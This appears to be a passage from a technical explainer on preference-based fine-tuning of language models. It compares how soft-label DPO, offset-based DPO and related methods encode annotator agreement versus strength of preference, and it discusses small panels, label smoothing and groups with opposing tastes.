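In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger difference in reward always produces a more lopsided vote, so stronger preferences mean more agreement. Among real annotators, agreement and strength of preference can vary independently. Ten people may all slightly prefer A, or seven may slightly prefer A while three strongly prefer B.

Suppose that every vote enters the offset loss separately, with Δ = 0 for a slight preference and Δ = 2 for a strong one. Amini and colleagues didn't test this version, but its optimum is easy to calculate.

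| Votes | Soft-label DPO's gap | Gap with an offset for each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 slight for A, 3 slight for B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 7 slight for A, 3 strong for B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 7 strong for A, 3 slight for B | 0.85 | 2.43 |
| 10 slight for A | +∞ | +∞ |

On a vote of six to four, a minority with strong enough preferences can reverse the result. If the majority's preferences are slight, the gap favours B, the minority's choice, once the minority's offset exceeds 1.10.

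The methods differ in which of the two their gap encodes:

| Method | What the reward gap encodes |
|---|---|
| Soft-label DPO | Agreement |
| Geometric averaging | The majority's direction, with agreement affecting only the speed |
| DPO with an offset | Intensity, through the strength of the push |
| Margins with a learned scale | A mixture of intensity and whatever the scale has captured |
| DPO-PRO | Agreement, reduced to allow for uncertainty |
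| Variance-aware reward model | Intensity in the difference between averages, if the threshold labels are sound; agreement after dividing by the spread |

Amini and colleagues object that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its strength. Vote shares have the advantage that each vote counts equally, whereas one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues' audit found that annotators agree more when ratings are stronger, but NVIDIA's filtering of the scores may have produced much of that pattern, so it isn't safe to substitute either measure for the other.

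### Small panels and single labels

Small panels are often unanimous by chance, and a unanimous vote gives soft-label DPO an infinite target. A single label is usually worse, because, as *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues, the distribution of votes estimates the true probabilities far better than any single vote. In Kohli's experiments, ten annotators per item gave 87–95% of the improvement that 100 gave in matching the full distribution, but ranking items by how much people disagree required 20 to 50 annotators per item.

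A network can also improve on the raw shares by pooling similar examples. In a study of how severe people consider abusive comments, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), trained models predicted a held-out label better than the comment's other labels did (a Brier score of 0.49 against 0.61, where lower is better). Pooling doesn't help on pairs that the network memorises. A standard statistical remedy for those pairs is to add one imaginary vote to each side. Three votes to none then gives a target of 1.39, and ten to none gives 2.40, so the smoothing has less effect as votes accumulate.

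Most datasets have one label per pair, which makes soft-label DPO identical to DPO. A developer can get soft labels from a language model, but in the geometric-averaging study most of these labels on standard datasets were above 0.95, and the researchers had to build new pairs to get less certain ones. PLC-DPO uses the policy's own gaps to identify close calls, but its tie state barely distinguished contested pairs from unanimous ones. With a budget of 10,000 votes, collecting ten votes per pair shows which pairs are contested, but covers 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000.

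### Two groups with opposite tastes

If seven people always want a short answer and three always want a long one, a gap of 0.85 describes neither group. Adding a normally distributed spread around that gap doesn't solve this, because a normal distribution puts most people near the average, and nobody in this example is there.

The small gap can be defended on the grounds that a single policy has to serve everyone, and 0.85 is the correct probability for a randomly chosen annotator's vote. It summarizes the population fairly but is a poor guide for answering any particular user. To learn separate rewards that serve both groups, the developer needs to know who cast each vote, or something about those people.
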